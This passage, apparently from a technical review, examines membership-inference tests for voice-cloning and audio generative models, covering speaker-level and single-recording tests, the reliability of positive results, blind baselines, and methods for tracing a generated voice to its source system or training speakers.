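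The last row matters for applying the test to real products, because developers who adapt a model to a new voice often stop fine-tuning early to avoid overfitting. The main result comes from a model fine-tuned for 50,000 steps on a few thousand clips. After 2,500 steps, the test was still clearly better than guessing, but it missed four out of five members at the strict threshold.

At a 1% false positive rate, the test found 88.1% of male members but only 83.3% of female members. The researchers suggest that women's voices vary more as a group, which makes the scores of members and non-members overlap more. They may be right, but the comparison splits 50 people by both sex and membership, so one or two unusual voices could produce a gap of this size.

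### Did the model already know the test clips?

Cai and colleagues say their tester doesn't know whether the test clips overlap with the training data. In their experiment there was probably a lot of overlap, because they drew the members' test clips at random from the members' recordings. They used a different random seed from the one that selected the training clips, but that doesn't keep training clips out of the test sample.

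The size of the overlap depends on how the researchers divided the 50 speakers. If half were members, those 25 had about 10,000 VCTK recordings in total, and the fine-tuning set used 5,000. A randomly chosen test clip from a member would have had a 1 in 2 chance of being a training clip, and the chance that at least one of three was a training clip would have been 7 in 8. British Dialect has only about 149 recordings per speaker, so 25 members would have had about 3,700, of which the fine-tuning set used 3,000. About four in five of their test clips would have been training clips. The test also did better on British Dialect, which the researchers attributed to the more distinctive accents, but heavier overlap would have the same effect.

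In the earlier work, attacks worked better when the test clips were themselves in the training data. Miao and colleagues reached up to 93.62% accuracy on members when they tested only with clips the recognizer had trained on, far above the accuracy with other clips of the same people. They advise users to test with clips that are likely to be in the training data. The attack by Chen and colleagues also worked better with training clips. Without them, it found 5% to 84% of members at a 1% false positive rate across five systems and three collections. Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, also kept members' test clips out of their speech recognizer's training data. Even in their most favorable setup, they found only 9% to 15% of members at a 1% false positive rate, although the AUC was between 0.81 and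 0.85.

These figures don't transfer directly to text-to-speech. A speech recognizer should produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, so its training does little to make it encode the speaker's identity, while a text-to-speech model has to reproduce the voice. Changing the words had only a small effect, which also suggests that the test by Cai and colleagues doesn't depend entirely on memorized recordings, though the model still had the original clip as its reference in that experiment.

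The test would probably still work without the overlap, but less well. Setting aside some of each member's recordings before fine-tuning and testing only with those would settle the question.

Testing with the same recordings the model was trained on is realistic in some cases. If a company collected a celebrity's interviews from the web, the celebrity would probably test with those interviews. An actor whose old studio sessions were used for training would have to test with other recordings, so the published figures are probably too optimistic for that case.

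The amount of speech per person also inflates the test's results. When there were 25 members, each contributed about 200 clips on VCTK and 120 on British Dialect. Chen and colleagues suspected that systems memorize speakers less well when trained on fewer recordings of them. Their attack did worst on a Chinese dataset with only about 16 training clips per speaker, where it identified between 5% and 28% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

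### How many people were in the test

The 1% false positive rate comes from repeated tests on fewer than 50 non-members. If the speakers were split evenly, there were 25 non-members, each making up 4% of the group. Testing many sets of clips from the same people shows how the score varies with the choice of clips, but gives little information about how it varies between people.

Variation between people is the bigger worry. Some voices are easy to imitate because they are close to the typical voice the model has learned. If a non-member has such a voice, nearly every set of their clips will score high, and the test will flag them repeatedly. A sample of 25 non-members could easily include nobody like that. If the test flags a share p of all non-members in this way, the chance that none of them appears among 25 people is (1 − p)²⁵, which is still 5% when p is 0.11. So a test that flags none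 of 25 non-members could still have a true false positive rate of about 11%.

Chen and colleagues had 1,222 non-members in two of their three collections, enough to report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For LibriSpeech they had only 521, so they used 0.2%. A text-to-speech experiment on that scale would take more work because the tester has to generate audio for everyone, but it is feasible at 15 requests per person.

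### Did the base model already know the voices?

The developers of the three models trained them on large collections before Cai's team fine-tuned them. F5-TTS was trained on Emilia, a public dataset, and XTTS-v2 on audiobook collections, some of them internal. CosyVoice2 was trained on undisclosed company data, which could include VCTK, a standard public collection.

The model's earlier familiarity with some speakers can't explain the high AUC. The researchers assigned speakers to the two groups at random, so familiarity would help members and non-members about equally. If anything, it would weaken the test, because the model would already imitate the non-members well. The AUC also rose steadily with more fine-tuning, which would not happen if members simply had voices that were easier to imitate. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model with differential privacy, which limits what it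 can learn from any one example, the AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.54. If the two groups had differed from the start, the test would still have told them apart.

In this experiment, a "non-member" is someone whose recordings were not in the fine-tuning data, though the base model might have learned from them. In a real audit, a false positive by that definition could be a correct detection of use in the original training. But the experiment doesn't show that the test can detect people who appear only in the base model's training data, where one person's share is tiny. The small gaps in the imitation studies of the previous section suggest that this would be much harder.

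A real tester also can't randomly assign people to be in or out of the training data. The suspected members' clips and the comparison clips will often come from different sources, and Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* that such differences alone can look like membership. The next section examines this problem.

### What a positive result is worth

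In the earlier example of 1,000 people with ten members among them, more than half of the positive results were false. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue for reporting the positive predictive value, which is the probability that someone is a member given a positive result. It depends on the prior, the probability that the person was a member before anyone ran the test:

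probability of membership = (T × prior) / (T × prior + F × (1 − prior))

Here T is the share of members the test finds and F is its false positive rate. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, T is 0.853 and F is 0.01. With a prior of one half, the probability that a flagged speaker was in the training data is 0.4265 / (0.4265 + 0.005), or about 99%. With a prior of one in a hundred, as in the example of 1,000 people, it is 0.00853 / (0.00853 + 0.0099), or about 46%.

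A positive result is 85.3 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so it multiplies the odds of membership by 85.3. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 85.3 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become 85.3 to 99, which is slightly worse than even.

The table also includes two less favorable cases. In one, the developer stopped fine-tuning after 2,500 steps. In the other, the true false positive rate is 11%, the highest rate that is still plausible after a test on 25 non-members produces no false positives.

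| Prior | As measured (T 85.3%, F 1%) | Light fine-tuning (T 18.8%, F 1%) | More false positives (T 85.3%, F 11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 68% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 2% | 1% |

A narrator who recorded for one of the company's suppliers and then heard a familiar voice in its product might start from a prior of one half that their recordings were in the training data. A regulator who tests everyone in a directory of voice actors might start from one in a hundred or less for each person. Under most of these assumptions, a positive result would be strong evidence in the narrator's case, while in the regulator's case it would be a reason to ask the company for its records.

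Using more clips would not help the regulator much. Going from three clips to nine raises the share of members found from about 85% to 95%, but with a prior of one in a hundred, a positive result would still mean only a 49% chance of membership. Cutting false positives would help far more. For a positive result to mean a 95% chance of membership at that prior, a test that finds 85.3% of members could wrongly flag only about one non-member in 2,200. This is the practical reason Carlini and colleagues advise judging such tests at very low false positive rates, and nobody could confirm a rate that low with a few dozen people.

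The calculation also assumes that the tester knows which threshold gives a 1% false positive rate. Cai and colleagues could work this out because they knew who the non-members were, but an outsider doesn't. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) studied testers who must set the threshold using substitute models they trained themselves. They worked with image classifiers and purchase records, not speech. The actual false positive rates differed from the intended ones, and when at most 10% of candidates were members, positive results often went from almost perfectly reliable to much less reliable. The records flagged at the strictest thresholds also changed a lot between training runs.

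A tester working with speech can avoid part of this problem, because the speaker-level test doesn't need a substitute model. The tester could recruit people who are very unlikely to be in the training data, record them under conditions similar to the suspected member's clips, run the same requests on the same model and see how high they score. A few hundred volunteers would give a usable estimate of that model's false positive rate, though not one precise enough for the regulator.

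A second positive test on the same person adds less evidence than the first. If the results were independent, each would multiply the odds that the person was in the training data by 85.3. But if the first was positive only because the voice is easy to imitate, the second will probably be positive for the same reason. Documents, such as a contract or a dataset's list of contributors, are more useful as a second piece of evidence because their errors have different causes.

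A negative result doesn't rule out that the developer trained on the speaker's voice either. The test misses 14.7% of members even under the measured conditions, so a speaker with a prior probability of one half would still have about a 13% chance of being a member after a negative result. After light fine-tuning, that chance would be about 45%, so the negative result would provide almost no evidence.

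## Testing for a single recording, and what can fake a positive result

Even a reliable speaker-level test wouldn't reveal which of a person's recordings a company used. That matters if one of them is a private voice message, or if an actor licensed some sessions and not others. A record-level test uses a recording and its transcript to try to determine whether that exact recording was in the training data. Cai and colleagues built both kinds of test and ran them on the same fine-tuned models.

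### How the record-level test works

The test again uses recitation, but a general likeness is no longer enough. Given an unfamiliar recording, a good model will say the right words in roughly the right voice, with a generic melody and generic pauses. A model that trained on the recording tends to reproduce more of its small details, such as how the pitch moves within a word. Speaker encoders discard those details by design, so the test compares the two recordings moment by moment:

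1. Request the recitation ten times with different random seeds.
2. Run the real and the generated recordings through WavLM, a network that learned about speech by filling in hidden stretches of it. WavLM divides audio into short frames and describes each frame with 1,024 numbers at each of its 24 layers.
3. Align the frames of each generated recording with the frames of the real one.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the matched frames, separately for each layer.
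5. Feed the resulting sequence of similarities to an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order and outputs one score. It can learn that a long run of close matches is stronger evidence than the same number of scattered ones.

The LSTM has to be trained on examples for which the right answer is known. To get them, Cai's team fine-tuned a second copy of the base model, called a shadow model, on clips from some of the 50 speakers they had set aside. They then trained the LSTM on the shadow model's output for clips that were in the shadow model's training data and clips that were not. The tester therefore has to know which public model the company started from.

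Step 3 is necessary because the model rarely speaks at exactly the pace of the original. Dynamic time warping, a method from early speech recognition, pairs the frames of two recordings so that they stay in order, every frame has at least one partner, and the total difference between paired frames is as small as possible. For example, if a single number describes each frame, the real recording might have four frames, 1, 3, 7 and 2, and a slower generated version might have six, 1, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 2. The best pairing matches the real 1 with both generated 1s, the 3 with the 3, the 7 with both the 6 and the 7, and the 2 with the 2. When a real frame has several partners, the test averages them, which gives 6.5 for the third real frame.

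| Real frame | Generated, cut to four frames | Generated, shifted by one frame | Generated, warped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Total difference | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |

Fine alignment also mattered in the experiments. On CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK, the AUC was close to chance when the researchers only cut or padded the generated recording to the right length. It was 0.697 when they stretched the whole recording evenly, 0.807 when they shifted it, and 0.896 when they warped it. Warping probably also discards some evidence, because reproducing the original timing exactly no longer raises the score.

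### What the test finds

Across the three models and two datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The strict measure is much less impressive. At a 1% false positive rate, the test found 28.1% of the members for CosyVoice2 on VCTK, and conditions changed that figure a lot:

| CosyVoice2 on VCTK | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.896 | 28.1% |
| One request instead of ten | 0.863 | 22.6% |
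| Half of the content words replaced | 0.837 | 15.4% |
| 2,500 fine-tuning steps instead of 50,000 | 0.692 | 3.9% |
| 100,000 fine-tuning steps | 0.924 | 40.6% |
| Recordings with less than 20% silence | 0.943 | 40.6% |
| Recordings with more than 60% silence | 0.748 | 12.9% |
| Recordings under 2 seconds | 0.857 | 28.2% |
| Recordings over 5 seconds | 0.916 | 39.5% |

The tester needs an accurate transcript and a clean copy of the whole recording. Replacing words in the transcript barely affected the speaker-level test, but it nearly halved the share of training recordings that the single-recording test found. Using only half of the recording as the reference, or adding noise, lowered the AUC to between 0.690 and 0.746.

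Longer recordings with less silence appear to be at higher risk, as do louder ones and those with more high-frequency sound. Some of this difference may come from the test rather than the model. A mostly silent clip gives the test little to compare, so the test could miss it even if the model had learned it just as well.

A positive result multiplies the odds that the recording was in the training data by about 28. With a prior of one half, that gives a probability of about 97%, and with a prior of one in a hundred, about 22%. A negative result lowers a prior of one half only to about 42%, because the test misses almost three-quarters of the recordings that were in the training data.

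In Cai and colleagues' experiment, stopping the fine-tuning early protected recordings much better than it protected speakers. The record-level test found only 3.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the speaker-level test still found 54.3%. A company that stops early might therefore leave good evidence that it used someone's voice but almost no evidence of which recordings it used.

### Other recordings by the same person

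Part of the AUC of 0.896 could come from recognizing a familiar speaker rather than a familiar recording. The non-members in the main test were either unused clips of training speakers or clips of people the model had never trained on. If the two groups of speakers were equally large, about two-thirds of the VCTK non-members came from people outside the training set. On British Dialect, where fine-tuning used up most of the training speakers' clips, it would be about five in six. A test that could only recognize voices would do fairly well against these non-members.

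Cai and colleagues therefore ran a harder version in which every non-member clip came from someone whose other clips were in the fine-tuning set. The test still did clearly better than guessing, and at low false positive rates it did about as well as before. So it detects something specific to individual recordings.

It might still confuse recordings that are more alike than two different sentences. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They argued that such tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which one was in the training data. In speech, the closest match to a training recording is another take of the same line by the same person. Each VCTK speaker's recordings are of different sentences, so we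 can't learn much about second takes from the harder test. An actor who delivered one take to a studio and later published another could get a positive result for both.

### Which part of the model holds what

CosyVoice2 has two main parts. A language model turns the text into a sequence of audio tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound, and an acoustic decoder turns the tokens into a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Cai's team fine-tuned each part alone and repeated both tests:

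| Part that was fine-tuned | Speaker-level AUC | Record-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.980 | 0.896 |
| Language model only | 0.728 | 0.818 |
| Acoustic decoder only | nearly the same as both | 0.685 |

Information about speakers leaks mainly through the decoder, which determines how the voice sounds, while information about individual recordings leaks mainly through the language model, perhaps because it learns the rhythm and melody of particular sentences.

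The other two models fit this pattern. Fine-tuning XTTS-v2 leaves its acoustic decoder unchanged, and XTTS-v2 leaked the least information about speakers. F5-TTS doesn't generate speech piece by piece as a language model does, and it leaked the least information about recordings, with an AUC of 0.800 on VCTK and 0.844 on British Dialect. The three models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support.

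Fine-tuning only one part of the model may not protect people, because at least one of the two tests still did better than guessing whichever part was tuned. Freezing the decoder would also presumably make the model sound less like the person, which defeats the purpose of most fine-tuning.

### Models trained from scratch

All of these results come from fine-tuned models. A recording, like a speaker, should be harder to detect if it was only in the original training data of a large model.

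The earliest work on speech generation used small models. Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, tested three diffusion models for text-to-speech. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to a recording and having the model predict the noise. An obvious membership test repeats this with the suspect recording and checks how small the error is, but the answer depends on which noise the tester happens to draw. Proximal initialization avoids the randomness:

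1. Give the model the clean recording and ask it to predict the noise.
2. Add that predicted noise to the recording, at a much higher level.
3. Ask the model to predict the noise again, and measure how far the two predictions differ. A small difference suggests a member.

This method takes two requests, while an earlier method used for comparison took 62. The tester doesn't need the model's parameters but does need its intermediate outputs, which a service that returns only finished audio doesn't provide.

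For Grad-TTS, which produces spectrograms, the AUC was 0.996 on LJSpeech, which contains recordings of one reader, 0.878 on VCTK and 0.954 on LibriTTS. At a 1% false positive rate, the test found 20.6% of members on VCTK and 30.0% on LibriTTS. Kong's team split each collection at random by recording, so these results are for detecting individual recordings, and every non-member on LJSpeech came from the training speaker. On DiffWave and FastDiff, which produce sound waves directly, the AUC on LJSpeech was only 0.524 and 0.544. The team recommended such models for privacy.

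Later evidence weakens that advice. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained DiffWave on music and compared it with MusicLDM, which works on a compressed version of the sound. With full access to each model, they disturbed a half-finished generation and measured how large the disturbance had to be before the result was clearly degraded. Training recordings tolerated larger disturbances. The AUC was 0.66 to 0.67 for DiffWave and 0.59 to 0.61 for MusicLDM, so DiffWave, which produces sound waves, leaked more. At a 1% false positive rate, the test identified 13% to 20% of training recordings, 3 to 8 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

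For larger models, the signal from a single recording mostly disappears. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tried a range of attacks on four generators of sound and music:

| Model | Training data | Best AUC for one recording | Recordings needed when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | about 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 900 |
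| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 20 |

Testing a single recording gave a useful signal only for TANGO, which has a small training set. The best attacks found 16% to 17% of its training recordings at a 1% false positive rate. Proximal initialization did no better than guessing on AudioLDM2 and barely better on TANGO, although it had worked on Grad-TTS.

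Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, also got results close to guessing on MuseGAN, an older model that writes music as notes. They then tried to force memorization by training it on a tenth of the data for ten times as long. Of the pieces that the attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, about 11% were, compared with about 10% for random picks. But their other attack measured the distance between pieces note by note, which they acknowledge may be a poor measure of musical similarity.

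None of these studies tests a large voice-cloning model, where the tester can supply the suspect recording as a reference. Recitation might extract more from such a model than the attacks on music and sound generators did.

### Pooling many recordings

The last column of the table comes from dataset inference, which asks whether a developer used a whole collection. The tester scores the suspect recordings and an equal number of reference recordings that are known not to be in the training data, then checks whether the suspect scores are higher on average than chance would explain. Proboszcz and colleagues used Welch's t-test. With n recordings in each group:

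t = (mean suspect score − mean reference score) / √(variance of suspect scores / n + variance of reference scores / n)

The denominator shrinks as n grows, so even a tiny gap becomes detectable with enough recordings. A result at the 1% significance level takes a t of about 2.33. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the means are d standard deviations apart, the tester needs roughly

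n = 2 × (2.33 / d)²

An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a d of about 0.74 and requires about 20 recordings. An AUC of 0.55 requires about 340, and 0.52 about 2,200. These estimates are close to the measured figures for TANGO and AudioLDM2 but fit AudioGen and FIGARO poorly, probably because dataset inference combines the scores of several attacks, and the combination can be better or worse than the best single attack.

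Proboszcz and colleagues note that most individual artists don't have 300 or more clips. Voice professionals usually have more material, since a single audiobook contains thousands of sentences. Pooling might therefore suit narrators better than musicians, although the study didn't test it on individual voices.

Reference recordings are hard to find. The test is valid only if they come from the same distribution as the suspect recordings, meaning that the two groups differ only in whether the developer used them. If the suspect recordings are cleaner or longer, pooling can make the resulting difference in scores look very significant. The 100% accuracy of the set-level attack by Chow and colleagues can also mislead, because each result was a single comparison between one training set and one test set, which could only come out as 0% or 100%.

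### Tests that detect the dataset instead of the training

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that members and non-members in published test sets often differ in ways other than membership. They ran "blind" classifiers, which never query the model, on eight such sets for text and image models. On all eight, a blind classifier beat the best published attack. One set used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. At a 5% false positive rate, the best attack found 43.2% of members, while a classifier that looked only at which words appeared found 94.7%. An attack that scores well on such a set may just be distinguishing old pages from new ones.

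Dong and colleagues extended this check to audio in March 2026. They studied Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo, which listen to audio and respond in text, and whose training data is documented. Their attack combined 30 measures of the model's confidence in its own response. They compared it with three blind classifiers, one using metadata such as duration and file size, one using the words, and one using simple acoustic features such as pitch and loudness. Members came from each dataset's official training split and non-members from its test split.

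| Dataset | Attack on Audio Flamingo 3 | Attack on Music Flamingo | Best blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 (metadata) |
| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.789 (acoustic) |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.987 (acoustic) |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.667 (acoustic) |
| NSynth | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.627 (acoustic) |
| CochlScene | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.653 (text) |
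| Clotho | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 (metadata) |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.520 (acoustic) |

On LibriSpeech, the attack's AUC of 0.938 is not good evidence of severe leakage, because metadata separates the two splits perfectly. The attack's scores also had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the acoustic classifier. (LibriSpeech has a separate vocabulary problem, covered in the section on what remains after anonymization.) The researchers also compared training clips from two different datasets. The attack often told the two groups apart almost perfectly, even though every clip was a member.

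GigaSpeech is the exception, because the attack clearly beat all three blind classifiers there. This could reflect real memorization, or the simple classifiers may have missed some of the difference between the splits, which follow different transcription standards.

Both the blind classifiers and the attack were close to guessing on SPGISpeech and Clotho. Dong and colleagues then looked for the source of the small remaining signal on these two datasets and on VoxPopuli and NSynth. They replaced the audio with silence, noise or, on all but NSynth, a synthetic version of the same content, which for speech meant the same words in another voice. The attack's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54. They concluded that the models memorize the combination of a particular voice and particular words, not the voice or the words alone.

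The evidence for this conclusion is weak. On VoxPopuli and NSynth, the acoustic classifier had an AUC of 0.667 and 0.627, so the splits still differed in sound. Replacing the audio removes both that difference and the voice, so the signal would vanish whichever one caused it. The attack's scores on VoxPopuli hardly correlated with the blind acoustic scores, which gives the conclusion some support. On the two well-matched datasets, there was almost no signal to explain.

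This problem doesn't undermine the results of Cai and colleagues, who assigned clips from the same collections at random and trained the LSTM on different speakers. But it would affect someone using their method on a real product, for example a narrator who compares published audiobooks, which an engineer has cleaned up, with raw takes from a home studio. The model may reproduce the clean recordings better even if it never trained on them. The narrator should first train a simple classifier on the recordings themselves and, if it can tell the two groups apart, find better-matched recordings before testing the model.

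### False positive rates that hold up

Passing a blind check still doesn't prove that a test is sound. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false positive rate for a large commercial model. That rate is the chance that the test would flag this particular recording if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it means retraining the model many times, which outsiders can't do. Testing the existing model on other people's recordings shows how often it flags those recordings, which can be a different rate. In the paper's example, a model that never trained on a certain item would still appear to recognize it in half of all training runs, but would never appear to recognize any other item. The false positive rate for that item is 50%, but testing the other items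 would suggest that it is zero.

They also reject unpublished versions of the same work as a reference group, because publication can put related material into the training data even if the developer never used the work itself. For a voice actor, that material might be clips that fans reposted or interviews that quote a performance.

The objection is weaker for fine-tuned models. Repeating the fine-tuning on a few thousand clips is affordable, so an expert with access to the developer's data could train copies with and without the disputed recordings.

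For large models, Zhang and colleagues recommend creating the evidence in advance. A publisher could add a random number to each article, then later check how strongly the model prefers that number to the others the publisher could have drawn. If there were N possible numbers and a rank in the top k counts as a positive, the false positive rate is at most k / N, however the developer trained the model. They also accept as evidence watermarks that the owner adds before publication, and long passages that the model reproduces unprompted. Recitation doesn't count as unprompted reproduction, because the tester supplies both the words and the voice.

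A voice actor could adapt the random choice by recording two takes of each line and flipping a coin to decide which one to deliver. A model that never trained on the delivered takes should reproduce them more closely than the unreleased ones about half the time, and would have about a 0.02% chance of doing so for at least 18 of 20 lines. The takes wouldn't need to match in quality, because the choice between them is random. The method could easily miss real use, since two takes of a line are the kind of near neighbours that Rezaei and Liu found hard to tell apart, and it can't help with recordings that the actor has already delivered.

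## Tracing a generated voice back to the people it came from

A company may have trained on someone's recordings and still have built the voice in its product from somebody else's. Even a reliable membership test therefore doesn't show where a particular generated voice came from. People who ask where it came from can mean four different things:

| Question | Who might ask | What current methods can do |
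|---|---|---|
| Which system made this audio? (source tracing) | A bank that wants to know which cloning tool a fraudster used | Good results on known systems, much weaker on new ones |
| Whose training recordings caused this voice? (attribution) | A narrator who thinks an app's voice comes from her audiobooks | Clear definition, but apparently no method shown to work on speech unless the owner marked the recordings in advance |
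| Who spoke the original of a converted clip? | A journalist's source who relied on a disguised voice | Partial success, covered in the section on what remains after anonymization |
| Whom does this voice resemble? | Anyone with a collection of voices to search | Speaker verification can answer this, but a resemblance doesn't establish an origin |

### Which system made the audio

Synthesis systems leave small artefacts in their output, mostly at high frequencies. A source tracer is a classifier that learns these artefacts from labelled examples. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, trained one on 54 English text-to-speech systems from MLAAD, a public collection of synthetic speech. It correctly identified the system for 88.06% of the test clips. When they merged systems that differed only in training data or model size, leaving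 44 families, accuracy rose to 99.65%. The tracer could nearly always identify a system's design, but could not reliably identify its training data.

The tracer does worse on systems it has never encountered. It should have rejected all the clips from 11 such families but rejected only about two-thirds. For one system, Veena, it rejected just 2.4% of the clips and attributed nearly all the rest to a single known system, probably because both are built on the same Llama language model.

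In *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes*, Rubio, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) define a source as a combination of an architecture, a training dataset and the remaining details of training. Their tracer turns each clip into 128 numbers, of which 48 represent the architecture, 48 the dataset and 32 everything else. Each known architecture and dataset has a fixed target for its own block of numbers. If a clip comes from a known architecture trained on an unfamiliar dataset, its architecture numbers should therefore still be close to the right target.

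The test covered 64 sources, 43 of them new, with five example clips from each. The tracer scored 84.5% on F1, which combines the share of correct labels with the share of clips found, compared with 80.1% for a standard method. It did slightly worse than the standard method on familiar sources. All versions generalized better to new datasets than to new architectures, so the architecture seems to leave a more dependable trace than the dataset.

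This still doesn't identify training speakers. The dataset labels are names of whole collections, often with the language attached, so the 48 dataset numbers may represent a language or a recording studio. Identifying the dataset identifies a person only when the collection has a single reader, as LJSpeech does.

### Do tracers learn the system or the speaker?

If one system always speaks in a woman's voice and another in a man's, a tracer can tell the systems apart perfectly by learning the two voices. The errors Negroni and colleagues found suggest that this happens. When they tested the tracer on 38 other languages, average accuracy fell from 99.7% to 60.5%. Much of the drop came from four systems whose English training examples were all in the LJSpeech reader's voice. Without those four, accuracy was 89.1%, although leaving them out also removed four languages from the test.

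In *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes*, Xuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found no consistent sign that tracers do worse on unfamiliar speakers. They trained three tracers on four systems in several languages, and all three averaged slightly better on unfamiliar speakers than on familiar ones, for example 97.0% against 95.3%.

I trust the result from Negroni and colleagues more because the comparison by Xuan's team was weak. MLAAD has no speaker labels, so Xuan's team used a speaker encoder to group the clips into 18 clusters. They counted a cluster as familiar only if it made up more than about 7% to 9% of the training data. The average cluster made up 5.6%, so many "unfamiliar" speakers had probably been in the training data. Xuan and colleagues call for a larger study with known speakers.

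*Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models for audio deepfake model* (2026) uses a cleaner design that holds the voice constant. It trains four text-to-speech architectures on the same 24 hours of LJSpeech, so a tracer can't tell them apart by who is speaking.

Developers can also make their own models easier to trace. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Attributable Watermarking of Speech Generative Models*, gave each user a copy of a speech generator with its own built-in watermark. With 30 copies, they matched 93% to 94% of clips to the right copy. Accuracy fell to 23% to 31% after a combination of edits such as noise, filtering and speed changes, and special training raised it to 56% to 73%. Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable TTS*, use no watermark and instead train F5-TTS together with a detector that learns to recognize its output. Both methods can help to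 find the person who misused a model, but neither identifies the people whose recordings were used to train it.

### What it means for a speaker to have caused a voice

Attribution compares the real model with one that the developer never trained. Let D be the training data, D − s the same data without any of speaker s's recordings, y the generated audio, and c the text and reference clip that the user supplied. Then:

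effect of s on y = average log p(y | c; D) − average log p(y | c; D − s)

Here p is the probability that the model produces y. The averages are over repeated training runs, because two runs on the same data give slightly different models. An effect of zero means the model would have been just as likely to produce y if s had never been in the training data. Both models receive the same c, so any likeness that comes from the user's reference clip mostly cancels out.

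The definition can miss a speaker's influence when another speaker in the data sounds similar. Suppose two sisters with nearly identical voices recorded for a dataset. The log-probability of a generated clip is −100 with both sisters in the data, −101 with either one alone and −140 with neither. Removing one sister lowers it by only 1, so neither appears to matter, although the generated voice depends on having at least one of them.

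The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a person's contribution over every order in which people could have joined the dataset. With two sisters in the dataset, whichever joins first adds 39 and the other adds 1, so each gets 20. That seems a fairer basis for dividing royalties, but the voice would still exist if only one of the sisters had been left out.

### Estimating the effect

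The direct way to measure a training speaker's influence on a generated voice is to retrain the model without that speaker and compare the results. For 1,000 speakers, this takes 1,001 training runs, including one with every speaker, and each run is repeated several times to average out random variation.

It takes less compute to train many models, each on a random half of the speakers, and compare the models that included a given person with those that didn't. The same models can be used for every speaker. If results vary between models with a standard deviation of σ, the comparison across M models has a standard error of 2σ / √M. Detecting an effect of half of σ at two standard errors takes 64 models. Training that many is feasible when fine-tuning on a few thousand clips, but not for a model trained on as much audio as AuK.

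Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how the trained parameters would shift if a clip were missing. Let g(z) be the gradient for clip z, which describes how the error on z changes with each parameter. Let H be the curvature, which describes how sharply the total error rises around the trained parameters. With n training clips:

predicted rise in error on y without s = (1/n) × sum over s's clips z of g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

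Influence functions can underestimate the effect of removing a speaker, as a toy model shows. The model learns only the average pitch of four speakers at 100, 110, 120 and 210 hertz, which is 135 hertz. Retraining without the last speaker lowers the average to 110, a change of −25, but the influence function predicts (135 − 210) / 4, or −18.75. If the removed speaker had been one of 1,000, the prediction would have been within about 0.1% of the true change. The method is therefore least accurate for someone who supplied a large share of a small dataset, who is also the person most likely to have a valid claim.

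For a model with 300 million parameters, H has 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The theory also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does.

Another approach is to make the model unlearn the generated clip, then check which training clips it handles worse. Unlearning the output should also make the model worse at handling the training clips that shaped it. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) refines this method for diffusion models. According to the paper, earlier versions depend on sensitive settings and give little control over how much the model forgets. The paper also mentions dividing music royalties as a possible use.

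| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without each speaker | At least one training run per speaker | Affordable only for small or fine-tuned models |
| Retrain on random halves | Dozens to hundreds of training runs, shared by all speakers | Chance variation hides small effects |
| Influence functions | One gradient per training clip, plus an estimate of the curvature | Least accurate for speakers with a large share of the data |
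| Unlearn the output | A short unlearning run per output, then an error check on every training clip | Indirect, and sensitive to settings |

All four methods need the training data, and the last two also need the model's parameters. In practice, either the developer has to run them or a court has to order access.

No published study seems to have used any of these methods to trace a generated voice to a training speaker. The closest work is on music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes research that uses audio embeddings to link a generated piece to training recordings, and it warns that identifying the generator doesn't establish what the developers trained it on. An embedding comparison also measures only resemblance, unless someone checks it against the results of retraining the model.

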